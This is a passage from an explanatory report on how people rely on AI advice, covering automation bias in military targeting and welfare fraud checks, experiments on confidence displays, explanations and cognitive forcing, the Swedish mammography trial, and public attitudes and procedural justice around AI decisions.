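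Expertise also affects how people respond to AI advice. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, while those who got them all right switched 18 percent of the time. Skilled people need advice less, so some of their resistance is sensible, but it can go too far, as it did among the professional forecasters Logg and colleagues studied. The mammography results show that experts can resist wrong advice better than beginners but still accept a lot of it.

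The realism of the task does not fully explain the results. A replica of a targeting system, which is closer to military work than a series of aircraft pictures, produced aversion. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes experiments that put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. Its findings suggest that people may give an AI system's data no weight. But the radiologists were also doing a realistic task, and many of them followed wrong suggestions.

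How long people use a system, and how often it fails, may matter more than how realistic it looks. The aircraft experiments had only ten rounds, and the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants never had the months of correct advice that can make people complacent. Participants also had to give an answer before they saw the advice, an step that a targeting screen does not have to include. The experiments can measure how readily people defer to an unfamiliar adviser, but they were unlikely to detect the kind of lapse in attention that Patriot crews and Tesla drivers showed. Even if newcomers show little automation bias, people who have used a reliable system for a year may show a great deal.

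### Reliance under orders and time pressure

None of the four studies observed anyone in combat. Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. Participants in an experiment are also free to accept or reject the advice, whereas soldiers work under orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that standard procedures could tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The excessive reliance would then come from the procedures, not from the operator's own bias. She might report on a questionnaire that she distrusts the system but follow it anyway.

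Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes suspected combatants as targets, show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. The reporting, which War on the Rocks calls politically contested, describes operators who spent little time reviewing each proposal. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence threshold commanders had agreed to accept. Investigators should look at the operators' workload and attention if the first account is right, but if the second is, they should ask who chose the threshold and what evidence that person had. Measuring the operators' trust would not show which account is true.

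Speed can have the same effect as an order. Before 2026, an American Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps find and identify targets, to do work with 20 people that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. That leaves fewer people, with less time, to notice a mistake.

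Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. An officer who had to review all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, however little she trusted them. The system would produce 18,250 targets a year, so an officer who distrusted it enough to reject nine in ten would still approve more than 1,800, compared with at most 100 under the older process. A lower approval rate for AI recommendations therefore does not mean that the software has less influence on what the army does.

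The software can also influence a decision before an operator has anything to accept or reject. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building. The system has already selected which options he sees. He may examine that building carefully and still never learn about the one next to it. The aircraft experiments could not test for this kind of error, because participants saw every aircraft and had to identify each one before receiving any advice.

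## Correcting operators' trust

The right remedy depends on how an operator's reliance goes wrong. The caseworker lost about ten right answers on her 100 payslips, roughly four because she followed the software too rarely and six because she followed it on the wrong payslips. Telling her how accurate the software is overall might recover the four. It would not recover the six, because an overall figure doesn't show her which payslips the software has misread. To identify those, she needs a cue that differs from case to case, or time to check for herself.

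Better information helps operators only if they are free to act on it. A caseworker who accepts every flag because her manager told her to, or because she has three minutes per file, will probably keep doing so even if she understands the model well.

### Stating accuracy and known limitations

The easiest way to correct operators' general level of trust in a system is to tell them, before they start, how often it is right and where it fails. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues on automated cars. People who learned what the cars could and could not do trusted both a capable car and a less capable one more, and had fewer accidents with the less capable one. Knowing when the car would need help may have kept their greater trust from making them less safe.

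The figures have to be true. The West Point cadets switched to an adviser's answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, although it was no more accurate. People can sometimes correct a false figure from experience. In work by Rechkemmer and colleagues, which Wischnewski and colleagues' survey also covers, users soon disregarded wrong information about a system's reliability and adapted to what they observed. But a caseworker may wait weeks to learn whether a flag was right, so a supplier's exaggerated figure could mislead her for a long time.

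Specific warnings seem to work better than general impressions. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, one group saw no sample predictions. Three others saw confident samples, unsure samples, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. Only the fifth group's ratings of individual predictions differed reliably from those of the group without samples. The ratings did not depend on whether the samples showed a confident or an unsure system.

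The effect was small. All five introductions together explained about 5 percent of the variation in those ratings, and they had no clear effect on a general trust questionnaire once the analysis allowed for differences between the groups. The warning changed how well trust matched the system's performance, but only on some of the benchmarks. Still, an office can easily tell staff that flags on self-employed claimants are right half the time. A caseworker can apply that to a particular file, unlike a notice that the system sometimes makes mistakes.

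### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence figure on each output is meant to help with discrimination by showing the operator which outputs to doubt. An early and influential test was a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people predicted strangers' incomes with help from a model. In their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues report that showing the model's confidence helped these people calibrate their trust, while explaining individual predictions did not. They also report that uncertainty displays increased workload in some other experiments and led to over-trust when the displays were unreliable.

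Language models make the design harder, since one answer may contain a well-known fact, a doubtful figure and a chain of reasoning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word based on the model's uncertainty when generating it. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

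| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Shading the words made people agree with the model more, by about six points whether it was right or wrong. It therefore increased their reliance on the model without helping them judge when to rely on it.

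The step-by-step diagram had a different drawback. It was meant to encourage doubt, but it became a substitute for looking things up. People who saw it clicked links on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people who saw no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. One participant explained not checking by saying, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

The displayed confidence may be part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident, and they deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates. A model whose confidence predicted its errors well might have helped people. Word-level shading has a further weakness, because a model can split its probability between two synonyms when the fact itself is not in doubt, or assign high probability to every word of a false statement. An office should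 therefore test whether the displayed confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones before testing whether it helps staff.

### Why explanations can backfire

An explanation should let an operator find the flaw in a bad recommendation. This works only if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. Suppose the fraud model flags a claim because the claimant declared £900 of earnings and her employer reported £1,400. The caseworker can compare the two records in a minute and may discover that the employer entered the wrong month. If the explanation instead gives a weight of 31 percent to "employment type" and 22 percent to "payment history", the caseworker learns what influenced the model but not whether it was right about this claimant.

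In the second case, the explanation can still make her more confident. People may treat it as a sign that the system has good reasons, but the reasons given for a wrong recommendation can look as good as those for a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that explanations have often caused over-reliance. Its summary of common remedies lists explanations based on similar examples, or on the features that influenced a prediction, as having no effect on appropriate reliance.

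More detail about a model can also make its mistakes harder to notice. A survey by Wischnewski and colleagues cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people with a more transparent model became worse at detecting and correcting its errors, possibly because they had too much to take in. Other experiments in the survey found benefits. Visual explanations helped in one, and in another, explanations helped people working with an unreliable robot but not with a very reliable one.

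Explanations may be more useful against under-reliance. More detailed information removed the Israeli personnel's reluctance to approve strikes recommended by software. But wider acceptance helps only if the recommendations are good, so an office that adds explanations should check whether the extra flags its staff accept are correct.

### Making people answer first, or wait

*Cognitive forcing* slows people down so that they think about a case before accepting advice. The software might hold back its recommendation for half a minute, or ask for the operator's own answer first. An operator who has already decided that a payslip is genuine will at least notice when the software's recommendation differs. In the best-known work on this, as summarised by Ventura and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance and could improve the joint result,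 even when people also had explanations.

Reducing over-reliance is the easier half of correcting operators' trust. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether further remedies help people who have already answered once. They recruited 400 people online for two kinds of task: difficult reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test, and guessing the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was good about as often as it was bad.

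One group saw the advice unaltered. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model had given a low probability highlighted, in light pink below about 61 percent and in stronger red below about 37 percent. A fourth read the model's reasoning without its final answer, so participants had to work out its recommendation. The results below are for the law-school questions and count only cases where participants initially disagreed with the model.

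| Advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three remedies reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Withholding the answer and highlighting also seemed to reduce acceptance of right advice, but neither drop was statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two kinds of acceptance.

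There are reasons to doubt that a one-sentence standard reminder is the best remedy for over-reliance. The result rests on two law-school questions. It was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons of that ratio, some of them overlapping, so it could easily be due to chance. The reminder had no such effect in the bean task. Most people finished the whole session in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

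Withholding the answer worked poorly in the bean task because people relied on the model less but no longer relied on it more when it was helpful. Among people who saw the unchanged advice, 80 percent moved more than halfway towards it when it was better than their own guess, and 61 percent did so when it was not. Among those who did not see the final figure, both shares were about 45 percent.

The experiment also makes any remedy that reduces reliance look better than it is, because half the advice was bad. Suppose a caseworker disagrees with her software on 100 files, one of them is right about each file, and she behaves like the people who answered the law-school questions.

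| Advice | Right answers if the software is right on 50 | Right answers if the software is right on 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55 | 60.5 |
| With a reminder to verify | 63.5 | 67 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 57 | 54.5 |
| Without the final answer | 60.5 | 59 |

With highlighting, she gets two more answers right when the software is right half the time, but six fewer when it is right three-quarters of the time. A supplier could truthfully report that highlighting reduces over-reliance in both cases.

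### Practice and feedback

Operators who have never seen a system fail have little idea what a failure looks like, and practice with a reliable model may not include any errors. Trainers can deliberately add wrong flags of the kinds the model is known to produce. They then have to tell trainees the true error rate, or a recruit who saw 15 wrong flags in 40 will start work expecting far too many errors.

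Practice appears to correct operators' trust better than lectures do. In one experiment covered by Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, a training phase helped keep trust calibrated. In another, teaching people how a system works helped less than giving them explanations. Neither experiment isolates the effect of practising with system failures. The case for such practice rests more on the Patriot crews, whose rote drills taught them to react quickly and not to question the system.

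Practice also needs feedback. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that trust became better calibrated over 15 cases, but their participants never learned which predictions were correct. They could compare the system's confidence with its explanation, but that is a poor substitute for knowing the diagnosis. Experiments that did provide feedback on performance have had mixed results. Feedback improved calibration in some of the experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues review, but Lu and Sarter found no effect, whether the feedback concerned the user's performance or the system's.

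One reason may be that an individual sees too few cases. Suppose the caseworker gets the results of 20 flags on employees and 20 on self-employed people. If flags are right 90 percent of the time for employees and 50 percent of the time for self-employed people, she will almost certainly notice the difference. If the true rates are 90 and 80 percent, there is about a one in four chance that the flags on employees will look no more accurate in her sample than the flags on self-employed people. An office can solve this by pooling results from all its staff and showing each caseworker the totals for every kind of flag.

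The totals should also cover a random sample of unflagged claims and count the software's errors separately from the operator's. A running total is especially useful when performance changes. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people whose system fell from perfect to 80 percent reliability judged it less reliable than did people whose system had been at 80 percent all along.

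### Cues that appear only when trust seems off

An adaptive cue appears only when an operator relies on a system that is probably wrong or ignores one that is probably right. A constant warning reaches people who do not need it, and operators soon stop noticing it. Okamura and Yamada tried adaptive cues in a task where people looked for potholes with an automated aid. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, people who received such cues did better than people who constantly saw information about the system's performance.

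It is hard to know when to show the cue. The chatbot built by Ding and colleagues intervenes when its estimates of the user's trust and of its own trustworthiness differ by more than a set amount, and both estimates can be wrong. About 85 percent of the new evidence about the user's trust comes from whether she accepts the chatbot's outputs, and the rest comes from her own ratings. A caseworker who accepts flags on her manager's orders would therefore appear to trust the model, and would receive warnings she could do nothing about. The estimate of trustworthiness starts from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge as a flaw in their design.

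Adaptive cues need software that can recognise the cases on which its advice is poor. An office with such software could withhold the advice on those cases, or give those cases to someone else, instead of showing the advice and warning against it.

### The cost in work and goodwill

Many of these remedies take time. In Bo and colleagues' bean task, people who were not given the final answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who were, relative to the time each group spent on its first attempt. Highlighting also slowed people down, while the reminder hardly did. All three remedies made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also lowered its perceived accuracy and people's confidence.

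Those ratings are a weak objection, because a remedy that makes people notice errors should make a flawed system look worse. Ratings were also a poor guide to reliance, since frequent chatbot users rated the advice more highly than others did but did not rely on it differently. Dislike matters mainly if it leads staff to click through a prompt or avoid the software, and an office can check its records to see whether this happens.

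The extra time is a more serious drawback, but an office can ask for provisional answers on only some files. If each answer takes two minutes, 5,850 flags take 195 hours. Asking only on the 30 percent of flags where mistakes are most likely or most harmful reduces that to about 59 hours. In some jobs, as with the veterinary radiologists, the step may take no extra time.

### When better calibration does not improve decisions

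An operator can know exactly how far to trust a system and still be unable to improve on its decisions. Suppose software rates its answers as 90 percent likely to be correct on 70 files and 60 percent likely on another 30, and both figures are accurate. On its own, it gets 81 right (63 of the first group and 18 of the second). A caseworker whose trust matches these figures accepts the first group and decides the other 30 herself. If she gets 80 percent of those right, the total rises to 87. If she gets only half right, it falls to 78. Her trust is equally well calibrated in both cases, but the result depends on whether she has information that the software lacks.

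The same problem appears across many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely scores vary, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone by 0.23. In tasks that involved choosing between options, that loss was 0.27.

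The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, an AI judged 73 percent of hotel reviews correctly, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people alone scored 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the software.

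Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to these results. This is a reason not to expect much from either, but it doesn't prove that they never help. The comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and systems, and a display that helped in one experiment could have done harm in another.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown, but it has clearly not disappeared with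 newer systems.

The update did find that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. The explanations may have raised scores without helping people spot errors. If an AI is better than the people using it, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their scores, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers had also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

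An office may still have reason to keep people involved when people working with the AI do worse than the AI alone. The law may require a human decision, or a caseworker may notice hardship that accuracy scores don't measure. But the office can no longer assume that having a well-informed person review the software's answers is the best use of either.

### Dividing the work: the Swedish mammography trial

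The alternative is to change who does what. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A randomized trial of nearly 106,000 women compared this with a procedure in which software first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk examinations.

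*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent for standard screening. The rest were found later, mostly between screenings. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI. In the AI group, 82 cancers were diagnosed between screenings, compared with 93 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance.

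This is much better news than the average experiment on AI advice, but it is evidence about the workflow more than about trust. The software affected the work mainly by determining how many people read each examination, which no radiologist had to accept or reject. Trust could still matter when radiologists looked at the scores and marks, since a low score might have made some of them read less carefully. If so, the trial's results already include that harm, and the new procedure still found more cancers. Gommers and colleagues did not set out to measure how often radiologists followed right and wrong marks, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists' reliance on the software was well calibrated.

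The trial found that radiologists with AI outperformed two radiologists without it, which is the most important comparison for a screening programme. This also does not contradict the meta-analyses, because the trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone and so cannot show that radiologists with AI outperform the software.

How work is divided between people and AI can matter as much as the software. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* compared several arrangements. When AI sorted examinations by risk, programmes found about as many cancers as before and called back 11 percent fewer women for further tests. When AI replaced one of the two readers, the number of cancers found also hardly changed, but the effect on callbacks ranged from a modest fall to a rise of 90 percent. The largest rises came from programmes that called a woman back if either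 the AI or the radiologist flagged her examination.

The payslip office could make a similar change. If its software is better on blurred photographs and the caseworker is better on clear ones, the office can send the blurred ones to the software and the clear ones to her. Based on the earlier figures, this would give 84 right answers out of 100, compared with 74 when she decides for herself which advice to follow, and nobody's trust would have to change. The drawback for claimants who send blurred photographs is that no person would look at their payslips. The office might have a person check any of these that the software classifies as forged.

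### A procedure for an office

The office should first diagnose how caseworkers use the AI's advice, because the pattern suggests where to start correcting their trust. It needs a sample of files with known answers, along with the caseworkers' first answers, the advice they received and their final decisions. It should measure how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, then check whether time pressure or instructions explain the pattern.

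| What the decisions show | First remedy to try |
|---|---|
| Staff reject too much advice of every kind | Accuracy figures for each kind of case |
| Staff accept too much advice of every kind | Their own answer first, on files where errors do most harm |
| Staff follow about the right amount of advice, but on the wrong files | Specific warnings, or explanations they can check |
| Staff have no time to check, or orders not to | A change in workload or instructions |
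| Staff and software are each better at different files | A division of the work |

The office should then try one remedy at a time. If it introduces explanations, a training course and a confidence display together and results improve, it won't know which to keep. If results get worse, two harmful remedies may be masking the benefit of a useful one.

The office should test the remedy on files not used in the diagnosis or the training, with about the same share of software errors as ordinary work. Some caseworkers, chosen at random, should use the remedy while others work as before. The office should record how often caseworkers accept right and wrong advice, how many decisions are correct, the time spent and any harm to claimants, and compare the results with those of the software alone.

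Such a test has to be larger than most managers would expect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 percent in the share of wrong advice that staff accept, the office needs about 350 pieces of wrong advice in each group. If the software is wrong on one file in five, that means about 1,750 files per group, and more if caseworkers differ widely in how often they accept wrong advice. A small office could pool its results with others that use the same software.

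The office has to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the system. If a new version is better at reading clear photographs but worse at reading handwritten payslips, a caseworker who follows last year's warning will overrule the software on the photographs and trust it on the payslips.

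## Why affected people trust or distrust AI decisions

Claimants see too few of a fraud model's results to correct their trust in it the way a caseworker can. In Guo and Yang's formula, with the invented weights used earlier, three successes make up for one failure at the start. A caseworker might see three correct flags in a day, while a claimant whose case comes up once a year would need three years to see three correct decisions.

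People may not notice when an AI system judges them correctly. When a model that checks benefit claims for fraud correctly passes over an honest claimant, she gets no letter and may not know that software looked at her file. If the model wrongly flags her, she is asked for documents or doesn't get a payment. So if she knows of any decisions the model made about her, they are mostly errors. News coverage has the same slant, because reporters rarely write about a benefits office that pays the right people on time.

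### What people go on instead

The outcome is the most obvious evidence people have for judging an AI decision. Claimants may think well of a system that pays them and badly of one that refuses them, regardless of how careful the system is or whether the refusal was correct. A survey taken just after a decision may therefore measure how people feel about the money rather than how much they trust the system.

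People also judge a system by the institution that runs it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people with little trust in national institutions tend to be sceptical of AI as well. In Taiwan, for example, low trust in government and commercial institutions was associated with low trust in AI. This is a correlation, but it can be reasonable to distrust a system because of the institution that runs it. A claimant who knows that an office hid its last mistake has reason to doubt that it would admit its software was faulty.

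The welfare office's choice of software also shows a claimant what it thinks of her. *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025) describes trust between citizens and the state as running in both directions. Policymakers may trust automation too much and citizens too little, and suspicion of welfare fraud may be one reason they buy surveillance systems. A claimant could accept that a fraud model is accurate and still resent being treated as a suspect, and better test results would not address that complaint.

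Many people have no settled view. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) attributes the many neutral and "do not know" answers in its survey to a lack of information or experience.

### Procedural justice

People care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. Psychologists call the fairness of the process *procedural justice*, and began studying it in the 1970s, starting with court disputes. Four things matter most in this research: whether people can put their side of the case (voice), whether the authority applies the same rules to everyone (neutrality), whether it treats them with respect, and whether it explains its decision.

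Being able to comment on a decision can make the procedure seem fairer, even when the comments can't change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students received a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Students who commented before the target was set thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who commented afterwards, then those who couldn't comment.

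Software satisfies some of the four elements better than others. It can apply the same rule to every case, which should make it seem more neutral, but it usually gives people less chance to argue and cannot show respect as a person can. Whether people get an explanation depends on the software's design and the office using it. Procedural justice theory therefore predicts that many people will prefer a human decision-maker even if the software is equally accurate, especially when their circumstances need explaining.

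Amsterdam suspended Smart Check, a pilot system that scored welfare applications for risk and did badly on several of these counts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion.

How neutral software seems depends on what people compare it with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study of discrimination in public-sector hiring. AI looked better to people who had first thought about the limits of human decisions. People who considered AI first became more critical of human decision-makers. An agency could therefore raise support for its software, without changing it, by first asking people about biased officials.

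Interviews suggest why voice is harder to replace. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let property to tourists, using the example of a system Amsterdam had designed to find illegal holiday rentals. Thirteen judged the decision-maker's goodwill by whether a civil servant was involved. One said that owners might lie, but that officials should still give them "a chance to at least defend and argue". Twenty cared about the basis of the decision and wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken.

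Fair treatment can also lead people to trust a system more than it deserves. If a caseworker listens politely and then follows the system's mistaken flag, the claimant may trust the system more but be no better off. Under Jacovi and colleagues' test, that trust is warranted only if the listening makes wrong decisions less likely.

### Speed against wrongful refusals

Welfare agencies often justify using AI by its speed. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept for a faster decision.

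| | US, representative sample | UK, Universal Credit | US, choice between AI programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2022 | September 2022 | December 2024 |
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Wait with public servants | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time saved by AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0 to 50% |
| Extra wrongful refusals with AI | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 50% |

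In the first two surveys, participants rated each combination from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered for themselves, and the rest predicted the other group's answers. On average, a one-week gain in speed offset an increase in wrongful refusals of 2.4 percentage points in the American survey and 5 points in the British one.

Those rates do not show that people would accept the AI. When the British participants considered an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, their average rating was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. If the AI were a week faster but its wrongful refusal rate were 5 points higher, the extra speed would make up for the extra errors and the rating would stay about the same. People would still lean towards the public servant, as procedural justice would predict.

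The size of the trade is also uncertain, because "10 percent more" wrongful refusals has two meanings. If public servants wrongly refuse 30 percent of eligible applicants, the figure used in the third survey, the AI might wrongly refuse 33 percent or 40 percent. Among 1,000 eligible applicants, that would leave either 30 or 100 more families without money. An agency that wants to use such a rate should repeat the question with the increase stated as a number of people.

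Claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants, by an average of 5.9 points in the American survey and 5.7 in the British one. This difference is modest compared with the variation within each group. If both groups' ratings were normally distributed with the spread found for the equally good AI, a randomly chosen British claimant would be more reluctant than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56% of the time. Many claimants would welcome a faster decision from the AI, which many people who have never claimed would not want.

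Fear of mistakes does not seem to explain the difference. In the American survey the gap was widest, at almost 13 points, when the AI was only a little faster and made few extra errors. The third survey had people choose between pairs of AI programs, to measure separately how much weight they gave to speed and to errors. Claimants gave errors about 9 percent less weight than non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much weight. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Being heard may be one of them, but the surveys did not measure it.

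Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points in the American survey. In the British survey, people could earn up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee by predicting the other group's average answers to within five points, but non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points. The real gap between the groups was 5.7 points, so non-claimants had mostly assumed that claimants felt as they did, allowing for only about a quarter of the difference. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made no clear difference to these errors.

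Claimants guessed more accurately, underestimating non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the American survey and by less than a point in the British one. The British error could be due to chance. A benefits office that asks the general public or its own staff what claimants will accept is therefore likely to get an answer too favourable to the software.

These ratings measure a preference between two ways of handling a claim, although the Max Planck Society's press release describes the results as differences in trust in AI. Someone may distrust both options and still prefer one. Only the British survey asked about trust, and it asked whether replacing public servants with this AI would raise or lower participants' trust in the government. Across the combinations, preferring the public servant correlated strongly with expecting to trust the government less (0.77 for claimants and 0.84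 for non-claimants). Participants answered the two questions consecutively on similar scales, which probably strengthened the correlation. They were also predicting their trust, and nobody checked whether a real system changed it.

### What a right of appeal adds

Procedural justice suggests that people should accept an AI's decisions more readily if they can appeal to a human. The British survey tested this by telling some participants that dissatisfied claimants could appeal. Participants believed this, but the effect on their preferences was not statistically significant, and the estimate was only about a third of the difference between claimants and non-claimants. The press release says that the right of appeal "slightly increased trust", which is more than the published result supports.

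Offering an appeal may still have a small benefit, and the survey was a weak test of it. None of the participants had been refused anything, and they only read about the appeal as part of a description. An appeal would matter far more to someone who had been refused. Participants who already assumed that a government decision can be appealed also learned little from being told so.

Affected people may have good reason to give little weight to a right of appeal. If an appeal takes two months, a family wrongly refused benefits goes two months without them, even if it wins. Someone who lacks the time, documents or confidence to appeal doesn't benefit from the right. An office that wants to know whether appeals make its decisions more trustworthy should check how many wrongly refused claimants appeal, how long they wait and how often they succeed.

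### Putting a person in the process

Involving a person before the decision seems to affect people more than offering them one afterwards. After their interviews, Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment in which 223 people recruited online read about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version the AI decided and sent the owner a warning, while in the other it only screened the reports, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided. The experiment also varied whether the software used fixed rules or estimated a probability, and whether its data came from public registers or cameras.

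On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the process 1.25 points fairer when a civil servant made the decision. They also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, integrity and goodwill towards owners, but the goodwill rating was negative in both versions, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without.

Yurrita and colleagues argue that the civil servant made the process seem fairer by making the decision-maker seem more able and more principled. They separately estimated the effect through ability at 1.40 points and the effect through integrity at 1.23. Together these add up to more than twice the total difference in fairness, so the two ratings must largely reflect the same favourable impression. Participants also gave all the ratings in one sitting, so some may have decided that the process was fair and then rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity to match.

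The basis of the decision mattered less than the interviews had suggested. Neither the type of software nor the source of its data had a clear effect of its own on how people rated the decision-maker's integrity. People who agreed with the city's policy on holiday rentals gave slightly higher ratings. Answers to a survey about a welfare model may similarly reflect opinions about welfare.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Two found no significant difference in perceived fairness when a human only supervised the AI. Yurrita and colleagues think their civil servant helped because he made the decision himself, with the AI as an adviser. This is plausible because a supervisor who steps in only occasionally gives most people no one to talk to. But their experiment did not compare him with a supervisor, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

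The preference for human involvement extends beyond public offices. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, embedded an experiment in an online survey of 2,100 people in Hungary. Participants read about hypothetical decisions on medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment, made either with human involvement or automatically. They considered the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy in every field except investment. The reason may be that people mainly want a human involved when they might need to explain themselves, which they have little need to do when investing. The exception also fits the finding by Logg and colleagues that lay people often welcome algorithmic advice on numbers.

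The Hungarian ratings measure only trust in a decision, so they do not show whether a patient would trust the hospital less for using AI or would refuse the treatment. The preference for humans was also weaker among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities. These are correlations, so a course on AI might not make a sceptical claimant more trusting.

People may be wrong about what a human reviewer does. Participants in these experiments could not know whether the civil servant had three minutes per file, or a manager who expected him to agree with the software. He may not even know why the software flagged a file, as in the Dutch childcare case. A notice that "a person makes the final decision" can raise perceived fairness as much in such an office as in one where staff really check. The way to find out whether they do is to measure their reliance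 on the software, as described earlier.

### When another agency's software fails

Someone who has never dealt with a system may distrust it because of a similar one elsewhere. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, was to make mistakes doing the same job in Kentucky. Other experiments used the same design with other benefits.

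| Rating from 1 to 7 | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of wrong disability decisions in another state | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Reluctance to apply for family benefits | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Reluctance to apply for consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 |
| Trust in another police department | 2.52 | 4.02 |

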